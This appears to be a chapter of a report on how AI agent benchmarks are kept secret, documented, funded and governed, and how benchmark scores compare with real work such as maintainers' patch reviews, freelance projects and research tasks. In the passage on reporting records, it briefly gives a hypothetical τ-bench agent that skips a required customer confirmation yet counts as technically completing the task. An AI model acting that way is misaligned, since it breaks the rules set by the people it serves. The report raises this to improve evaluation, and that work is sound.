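The semi-private set exists because testing a closed model means sending every task to servers where the provider could keep it. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* therefore requires providers to agree not to retain the data, and turns off web search so that a model's queries can't spread the tasks. The foundation still accepts that tasks may leak over time. Providers don't receive the answers, but their staff could easily work them out, since the puzzles are meant to be solvable by ordinary people.

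The need to keep questions secret can prevent a test from being run at all. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* notes that Claude Fable 5 came with a 30-day data retention policy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have meant handing over the questions.

Keeping a test secret can also change what it measures. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. The semi-private run used OpenAI's no-retention mode, which doesn't let a model call tools. Land considers this a likely reason for the gap, along with service problems during the official run and the normal loss on unfamiliar tasks.

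ARC Prize Foundation checks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores. It currently accepts a new score from an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two differ by no more than 3 points. Land's result, announced in February 2026, would narrowly fail with a difference of 3.2 points. The limit looks too strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system truly solves 75% of both sets and the tasks are independent, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 3 points about 60% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty makes such differences less likely, but probably not by enough to justify the limit.

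A small gap between public and semi-private scores isn't always reassuring either, because a gap that narrows over time may mean the semi-private set has leaked. The comparison is more complicated for ARC-AGI-3, whose public games are harder than its semi-private ones. The foundation therefore expects higher scores on the semi-private set and allows a difference of 15 points.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes reversing ARC-AGI-2's balance of roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are meant to demonstrate the format, and they deliberately leave out some of the mechanics in the private ones. Developers can therefore learn less about the hidden tasks, but outsiders also have less evidence of what a score represents.

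### Sealed servers and scheduled renewal

ARC Prize scores contest entries on a private test set that only a few trusted parties can see. Entries run on a server without internet access, so no model provider receives the tasks. The organisers can also hold every entry to the same limits. In the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, each entry had eight hours to play three private games and could take at most 96,000 steps in each, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

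A sealed server excludes closed models, since a company is unlikely to hand over the weights of its best model. The best-protected scores therefore cover only models that people can download.

AgentBeats has the same difficulty, because a judge agent can keep its answer key to itself but has to send each task to the subject agent. The subject agent's developer can record the task if the agent runs on the developer's own servers, and a model provider can record it if the agent calls a hosted model. Secret tasks on AgentBeats can therefore be semi-private at best for such agents.

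Another option is to accept that tasks will leak and keep replacing them. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. Only the people who write and check a new task need to see it before its first use, though testing a closed model reveals the task to the model's provider. A new task is certain to be absent from a model's training data only if that data ended before the task appeared, so a yearly schedule protects less well towards the end of each year. Automatic generation, as in *A Matter of TASTE*, could make it easier to replace tasks often, but someone still has to check that each new task has a valid solution.

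### PowerAgentBench-SS

The method in *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) can be public while the test cases stay hidden. The benchmark tests whether an agent can find the most dangerous combinations of failures in an electricity grid. In the pilot, any two of 46 connections can fail together, which makes 1,035 cases. The agent can simulate 80 of them before submitting a ranked list of up to 20. A hidden evaluator calculates all 1,035 and checks the list against the 20 worst.

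The benchmark has three regimes:

- In the *open* regime, anyone can download the grid data and the software. The software may calculate the full answer, but it shows the agent only the results of the tools it uses.
- In the *sealed* regime, a separate host does the scoring and hides the answers, the evaluator's code and the random seeds that generate the test cases.
- In the *stress* regime, the same agent faces varied cases, reworded prompts or repeated trials, to test its reliability. The cases can be open or sealed, so stress testing adds no secrecy of its own.

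Outsiders can examine the method on open cases while the host hides only the details of the sealed ones, and new cases are easy to generate. But all eight cases in the pilot use the same grid with different demand and power output. The same weak connections may be dangerous in many of them, so a developer could learn a good deal about sealed cases by solving open ones. The public software runs only the open regime, so the pilot doesn't test how well sealing works.

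Whether the tests are open or sealed, the provider of a closed model sees the grid data and tool results that the agent passes to the model. In the pilot, this applied to GPT-5.5, which ran through OpenAI's service. The other three language models ran locally.

| Arrangement | Who can see the test tasks | What a closed model's provider sees | Can outsiders check the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | Everyone | Everything | Yes |
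| ARC Prize's semi-private set | The organisers and the providers they test | The tasks, under an agreement not to keep them | No |
| ARC Prize's private set on a sealed server | A few trusted parties | Nothing, because closed models can't enter | No |
| Tasks renewed on a schedule | Their writers at first, and everyone once published | Each task from its first test | After publication |
| PowerAgentBench-SS, open | Everyone | Everything | Yes |
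| PowerAgentBench-SS, sealed | The host, and each agent's developer if the agent runs on the developer's machines | Grid data and tool results, but not the answers or seeds | Only the method, using open cases |

Owners of secret tests could make them easier to trust by publishing a random part of each one from time to time. CAISI similarly suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest held out. Outsiders could then audit the published part, but the owners would have to write new tasks of similar difficulty to replace it.

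## Who documents, pays for and governs shared benchmarks

Benchmark owners can publish exactly how they ran a test even if they keep its tasks secret. Open tests need the same record, because readers can't interpret a score without knowing the harness, the limits and the number of attempts, even if they have read every task. Benchmark developers often omit these details, and few funders or governments have given them a strong reason to include them.

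### What benchmark papers leave out

For *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (May 2026), an auditor read the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are older static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. The auditor scored each paper on five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

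- **Benchmark identity:** the version, the tasks used and the grader
- **Harness:** its version, prompts, tools, stopping rule and environment
- **Inference settings:** the model, how it chose its words, the number of attempts and the date
- **Cost:** tokens, time or money
- **Failures:** how many there were of each kind, and on which tasks

The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the test or a *digest* of the environment. A digest is a code calculated from the contents of a container image, so it changes if anything in the image changes. Several papers gave only a tag, a label that a developer can later move to a different image.

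AgentBench, a collection of eight environments, scored highest of the agent benchmarks at 0.70, partly because of a table that counts failures by type. SWE-bench was among the lowest at 0.20, partly because of its age. Its paper tested models directly, before most coding harnesses existed, so it got zero for the harness field.

Removing the harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, slightly lowers the agent average, to 0.36, so the field doesn't pull that average down as the researchers say. The cost scores are also inconsistent. MBPP, a static set of programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got none for reporting the same thing. Without the harness and cost fields, the averages are 0.48 for agent benchmarks and 0.71 for static ones, so most of the gap remains.

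One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and the researchers think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Raising three of the agent scores by half a point each would add only 0.04 to the agent average. More seriously, the auditor couldn't open the full text of two papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, and used their abstracts and code repositories instead, so the audit may count details as missing, including costs, that the papers contain. Twelve famous papers also can't show what is typical, and a team may have worked carefully but written little down.

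The much larger collection in *Every Eval Ever* has similar gaps. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and test logs, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. For 98% of the results, they could not tell what service or software had run the model. That figure mostly reflects the sources that publish the most results. When each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally, 27% of results name the service or software and 23% give the temperature setting. Most of the collection covers single models answering in text, so these figures are only indirect evidence about agents.

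Missing details can hide large differences. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test because of differences in the evaluation harness.

### A minimum record of each run

The twelve-paper audit found omissions but no false statements. Its researchers therefore recommend that the software write the record automatically, instead of relying on reviewers to notice what is missing. They supply a template for a short file and example code that saves this file at the end of every run. The code is about 30 lines long for each of two open-source projects.

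Their template records how many attempts the agent made at each task, but it has no field for how much the score varied between runs. A team could fill in every field and still publish one lucky result. Bjarnason and colleagues showed how much identical runs can differ.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller record with six parts. Four separate the tasks an agent attempted, technically completed, completed within the rules, and completed to an outsider's satisfaction. The other two cover how often people had to intervene and how serious the failures were. A τ-bench agent that skipped the required customer confirmation, for example, would have technically completed the task but not within the rules.

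*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows why such detail is needed. Two agent systems failed on the same 28 prompts, but the records couldn't show whether the tasks were hard, something the agents needed was unavailable, or the systems' models shared a weakness.

Put together, the proposals suggest a record like this:

| Part of the record | What to write down | What readers can then check |
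|---|---|---|
| Versions | Benchmark, grader, model, harness, environment digest and date | Whether two scores come from the same test |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, reasoning effort, limits and internet access | Whether a setting explains a difference |
| Outcomes | Completed tasks, broken rules, and failures by cause | Whether the agent or its environment failed |
| Spread | The score of every repeated run | Whether a difference could be luck |
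| Cost | Tokens, time, tool calls, and dollars with the prices used | What each extra success costs |
| Traces | The full trace of each run, where privacy and security allow | Whether the grader was right |

Researchers largely agree on what to record, but not on a file format. *Every Eval Ever* stores each run in one standard file and converts results from three widely used evaluation frameworks, including Inspect. It accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. It also keeps contradictory results side by side and notes whether the model's developer or an independent group ran the test.

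A shared format can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 older benchmarks, they found that one official result consisted of empty answers that had all scored zero. On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun had followed the same procedure but selected different examples. The format exposed both problems, but the researchers had to investigate further to trace the second to a change in the order of the data.

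Other groups have started their own formats. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) is an early proposal for a vendor-neutral format, and *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "minimal reproducible evaluation package". If several formats survive, someone will have to maintain converters between them, a problem that common interfaces for agents also have.

A leaderboard's operator could ask for a record with every score and show which fields are blank, without waiting for everyone to agree. Developers with good scores might object to the extra work, but blank fields beside a high score would give them a reason to complete the record.

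### Who builds benchmarks, and why

Complete records help readers find a biased test, but they don't remove the reasons to build one. Most groups with the skill and money to build an agent benchmark gain something from it.

| Who provides benchmarks | Example | What they gain | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Princeton's HAL | Publications and grants | New work earns more credit than repairs |
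| Non-profits | ARC Prize's puzzles | Influence and donations | They may depend on developers for money or access |
| Model developers | OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified | Evidence about their own models | They compete on the results |
| Companies selling agents | Sierra's τ-bench | Attention from customers | They know what their product does well |
| Data vendors | Snorkel AI's leaderboards | Publicity for their data | They can sell training data to the companies they rank |
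| Governments | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Information for policy and purchasing | They may favour their own country's industry |

Funding can damage trust in a benchmark even when nobody has shown that the scores are wrong, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI built it with money from OpenAI, which had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and couldn't see a held-out set.

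Access to the problems was an advantage even if OpenAI kept that promise, because a company can tune its models to a test without training on it. The held-out set is good protection if someone independent reports its scores separately. Epoch AI could have avoided much of the distrust by publishing the funding and access terms before the first scores.

A company that sells agents has a different advantage because it can choose tasks that suit its product. DevRev, a business-software company, developed Enterprise Bench with the non-profit Laude Institute and released it on 9 July 2026. According to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, the benchmark tests whole agent systems on company data spread across several programs, where each user may have access to only part of the data. It covers accuracy, efficiency and safety, including whether the agent respects users' permissions. One method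 is to keep adding irrelevant data and check whether the agent can still find the answer.

DevRev says Enterprise Bench is vendor-neutral and has taken unusually good precautions. It published the data, the grading rules and the evaluation harness, which is built on Harbor. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Alexandros Dimakis, checked the benchmark, and anyone can submit results with supporting evidence. These measures make it hard to misreport a score, but they don't correct a biased choice of tasks. DevRev could reduce the risk of bias by letting competitors contribute some tasks and publishing scores on those tasks separately.

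Governments can pay for test data that no developer has seen. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. But governments aren't neutral either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the initiative aims to strengthen US dominance in AI. NIST (2026) lists "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models among the work of CAISI, its AI testing centre. CAISI's findings may well be right, but people outside the United States have good reason to want the full records of its evaluations.

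*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which companies compete on benchmarks, with language models as the actors. In the simulation, competition, investment and consumers' choices produce failures even though the individual benchmarks are sound. Such a simulation can show how these failures might arise, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

### Who pays to run, host and repair them

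Whoever wants a benchmark score usually pays to run the benchmark. HAL's tests cost about $40,000, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving fund the Princeton group behind them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results they collected would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a conservative figure because it excludes repeated runs, failed attempts, human labelling and the extra cost of agents.

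Costs are still rising. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that testing several agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in model credits, not counting the work of setting up and maintaining the software. They expect that whether an independent group can take part will depend more and more on its funding. Developers can help by giving evaluators free credits, but an evaluator who relies on those credits may hesitate to publish unfavorable results.

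Hosting is cheaper, and technology companies often provide it. Hugging Face hosts the *Every Eval Ever* data, and GitHub stores and runs AgentBeats leaderboards. The EvalEval Coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI as hosts of the coalition behind *Every Eval Ever*. Users pay little for hosting but depend on companies that could change their terms, so keeping a second copy elsewhere would be a cheap precaution.

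Repairing a benchmark takes mostly skilled labour. At HAL's average of $1.84 per rollout, running 19 agents once on both the old and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench would cost about $6,200. By contrast, OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems needed at least 828 reviews by engineers before anyone had corrected a task. *Every Eval Ever* rewards major contributors with co-authorship. That may work well for a new dataset, but it is less attractive to someone fixing a grader years later.

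Leaderboard operators could charge every listed company the same annual fee and use the money for audits. The companies would still be paying to have their own products tested, but none could get better treatment by paying more. A fee might keep out small developers, so universities and open-source projects would need an exemption.

Money also affects tests that developers arrange themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluators with too little money, information and time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them "employee-like" privileges, and Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. An embedded evaluator can see much more than an outsider, but the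 public gains little if the company can block publication.

### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

Most official guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Article 15, on high-risk systems, directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness. Neither article specifies which benchmark developers should use.

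The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. As International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- *internal validity*, meaning that the result is not caused by a fault in the test
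- *external validity*, meaning that the result carries over to real conditions
- reproducibility

These requirements are hard to meet for agents. A grader that rejects correct work threatens the first, simulated customers make the second hard to show, and hosted models that change without notice undermine the third.

In the United States, NIST's main guidance on testing agents is a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, for both language models and agents. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

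DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the draft recommends marker strings and a record of settings such as reasoning effort. It also describes fixed budgets for agents, for example 500,000 weighted tokens, so that no agent can win just by using more computing power. A budget makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of budget can determine the result, as the time limit largely did when GPT-5.4 ran in two harnesses on Terminal-Bench. Evaluators should therefore test at two or more budgets when they have the resources.

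Voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice if a large customer adopts it. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluation when agencies obtain AI systems. If agencies ask suppliers for tests that follow AI 800-2, a company that wants those contracts will have little choice but to comply. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another of its guidance documents, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much a system improves what people can do.

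The UK AI Security Institute contributes mainly through software and shared methods. Its framework, Inspect, includes many public benchmarks, so a university or company can start from the same code as a government evaluator. The institute expects that agreement between national institutes will make their evaluations easier to compare.

Much of that agreement comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2025, members published a joint exercise in testing agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They focused on finding problems with the methods and did not try to rank models.

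A year later, the network's guide to automated testing excluded agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and sandboxes. The guide refers readers to AI 800-2 and to academic work, including the papers by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Official bodies are therefore relying partly on university researchers for advice about agents.

Parts of the guide still apply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model when testing the most it can do. For agents, this means using the same grader for all of them and choosing a harness that suits the purpose of the test. The network also advises checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The UK AI Security Institute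 says the network wants evaluators to describe each test separately in their reports and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

| Document | Legal force | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies to the model, with no separate rules for agent benchmarks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | General requirements for evaluating models |
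| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Included |
| International network's guide | Voluntary | Out of scope, though many of its practices apply |

### Recommendations, and the case against a central standard

*Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) brings together researchers at Princeton, Stanford, the Brookings Institution and the UK AI Security Institute. Chen and colleagues summarise its recommendations for each group that could improve matters:

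- Leaderboard operators should report results in ways that help people decide whether to adopt an agent, and explain the rising cost of testing.
- Funders and conference organisers should raise standards and bring in researchers from other disciplines.
- Companies that use agents should share what they learn from real work.
- AI developers should work with independent evaluators. Those embedded in their companies need independence, openness and sound methods.
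- Governments should make testing a continuous part of their own AI projects from the first day.

Chen and colleagues also want evaluators to be free to choose their own questions and methods. A result is more believable when groups with different approaches reach it, and groups that disagree may discover that they defined the ability differently. Both benefits would be smaller if one institution set the test for everyone.

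Another objection to a central standard is that it may be too early to write one. NIST itself says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A standard written in the spring of 2026 could easily have required SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February and stopped recommending in July. Removing a faulty benchmark from a regulation would probably take much longer than withdrawing a recommendation.

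A central standard could also narrow what people measure. The international network warns that automatic grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score, and a compulsory test would spread that bias to every developer. Companies would have a strong motive to influence which test is chosen. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* already identifies a risk that independent evaluation will come to serve mainly the developers, because it takes place on their terms.

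These are good reasons not to impose a single benchmark, but much weaker reasons not to require a record. Evaluators could invent any test they liked, as long as they published its versions, settings, costs and repeated scores, and said who had paid for it and who had seen the tasks. Some traces would be unsafe to publish, such as when an agent finds a working attack on real software. In those cases, evaluators could give the full record to a public body and publish the rest.

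## Comparisons with work outside the benchmark

A full record shows how an agent earned its score, but not whether the agent would be useful to an employer. To find out, researchers have to compare benchmark results with work that somebody wanted done anyway. They have asked software maintainers to review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, given agents the research questions behind unpublished papers, and assigned them projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Agents usually did worse on this work than their benchmark scores suggested, for reasons that differ between comparisons.

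### Construct validity and predictive validity

*Construct validity* is how well a score measures the ability people take it to measure. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts a result outside the test, such as how many of an agent's bug fixes a software team will accept.

How accurately a benchmark measures a skill is a separate question from how well its scores predict results in other work. If a grader accepts many patches that no maintainer would want, the pass rate is a poor measure of the ability to fix software, but it may still predict which of two agents a maintainer would prefer. A benchmark might also measure skill at fixing well-described bugs very accurately and predict little about a programmer's output, because programmers spend much of their time working out what to fix.

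### Why benchmark tasks are unlike most jobs

Benchmark developers need tasks that agents can attempt unattended and that programs can grade consistently. They therefore favour tasks with clear instructions, tidy environments and results that a machine can check, whereas most jobs have none of these.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of professional work outside programming. In all three, the agent gets one prompt and submits one set of files, and it can't ask the client for clarification or revise its work after feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and unrelated projects for the agent to sift through, but the agent still doesn't have to consider a company's wider policies or strategy.

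OpenAI notes that issues and code changes in open-source projects often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Coding benchmarks built from these projects keep the issue and the tests, but don't show the agent the discussion that led to the change.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used for reinforcement learning, and point out that Harbor serves both purposes. A model may then do well on tasks of that form without improving much at messier ones. They also describe how benchmarks can underestimate agents. An agent that could do a job may fail the test because a website limits its requests or requires it to prove that it is human, and benchmark budgets are often too small to show what an agent can do with more time.

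Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In February 2026 the best scores on the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. These figures were not enough to work out what share of office work an agent could do.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the verdicts of SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader with those of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches from agents built on five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without being told which patches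 came from AI.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so some of their rejections must reflect personal taste or standards that have changed since. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. METR's figures imply that the grader passed about 58% of attempts, while the maintainers accepted about 33%, or 23% without the adjustment. METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in this gap because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure is based on only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which alone would allow a gap of 16 to 30 points.

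The gap has three sources. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests were too lenient, as audits of the same benchmark had found. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, a weakness of the agents that ordinary tests wouldn't catch. The rest of the gap comes from the setting, because each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the gap shows a limit on what agents can do.

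Some of METR's choices favoured the agents, such as asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The gap varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to agents from late 2026.

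### Developers working with AI

Maintainers judged finished patches, but most programmers work alongside an agent. METR tested this in a 2025 trial that randomly assigned when experienced open-source developers could use AI tools, because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it best. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers took longer overall when they had the tools, contrary to expectations. METR found the result surprising partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues without help.

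The two results are compatible. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug alone, and needs 25 minutes to instruct an agent and check its patch. If the patch is usable 40% of the time and useless otherwise, the average time with the agent is

25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes

which is slightly worse than working alone. In general the agent saves time only if the share of usable patches exceeds the checking time divided by the time to do the job unaided, here 25/60 or 42%. An expert who already knows the code does the job quickly, which raises that threshold. A newcomer might gain from the same agent.

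The slowdown is therefore evidence about the setting in which people worked as much as about the agents. The trial tested tools from early 2025, and agents that produce more usable patches, or patches that are quicker to check, could easily reverse the result.

### Agents as researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no test suite. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

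They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. They had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra money for computing and full web access.

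The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

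Both sets of authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were poor, and ended up with uninteresting negative findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

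The agents fell short despite receiving feedback. Each could ask another AI agent to review its draft, and in about 15 rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither tried a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

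The weakness therefore seems to lie mostly in the agents, although the harness could have contributed. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise had much the same failings. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, which left little for the paper.

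Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. If each of an agent's papers had probability p of acceptance, both would be rejected with probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%. The reviews and traces are more informative because they show that the papers were far below the standard and that different runs made the same mistakes.

The graders are the study's main weakness. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so it's unclear whether the agents lacked ability or time, although their unused budgets suggest that time wasn't the main obstacle. Including a paper by a person working under the same limits, without telling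 the graders who wrote each paper, would help with both problems.

The findings are more consistent with benchmark results than the rejections suggest. Agents already do well on engineering tasks with a fixed target, such as training a small model faster, and they did the engineering well here too. They had trouble deciding which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea, skills that few benchmarks test.

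### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 240 projects that people had already done for money. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, and they include animated advertisements, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, and half took more than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633.

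Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that meet this standard. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94%. Evaluators who reject almost everything will agree most of the time, so this figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

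When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now gives these as the leading results:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the top three results in July, reports a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%. By either figure, the rate had risen about sixfold in nine months. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ±5 points.

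Better models explain only part of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the new tests gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. Some of the low scores in 2025 were therefore due to a poor harness. Running an older model in the new set-up would show how many.

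The index's projects are still more self-contained than most freelance work. Its developers left out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take months to judge. Every brief contains what the agent needs. A score of 100% would show that agents could complete well-specified projects, but clients would still have to write the specifications.

Agents also did no worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, which conflicts with the assumption behind METR's *time horizon* that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. The time horizon, a common way of summarising progress, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish in minutes some coding that takes people hours. A time horizon measured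 on software tasks therefore can't be applied to design work.

### Professional tasks with automatic graders

Berkeley RDI has tried to combine real professional work with automatic grading. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks developed with more than 250 experts in 55 fields. The experts submitted projects from their own work. Programs grade the agent's files by comparing them with a reference result or checking them against fixed criteria. One task is to turn an electronic schematic into a circuit-board layout.

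Results from the release of Agents' Last Exam showed that a high score in one field may predict little about others. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, but it passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks on Agents' Last Exam and fewer than 10% of the hardest. Many of these tasks require an agent to operate desktop programs by sight, which Terminal-Bench doesn't test, so part of the gap comes from a real weakness in the agents. Faulty graders may account for another part, since *Veritas* found errors in about a third of the graders it examined.

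PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported an early result in which agents completed only about one task in four. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6%, according to Berkeley RDI. In November, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

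Some of that rise comes from a change in the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on the 147 tasks of the previous version. In the same harnesses, Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 8 points higher on the 122 tasks of version 1.1. The ranking of the top four is also uncertain, because only four tasks separate first place from fourth.

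These rates count only tasks that an agent completed in full. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%. Which figure better indicates usefulness depends on how long a person would need to find and finish the missing part. An employer can correct one wrong total in a spreadsheet in minutes, but may have to rebuild a circuit board with one wrong connection.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose a different approach for the most capable agents, called *open-world evaluation*. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live websites and real people. They study the trace closely and may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. The study by Kirgis and colleagues is an example.

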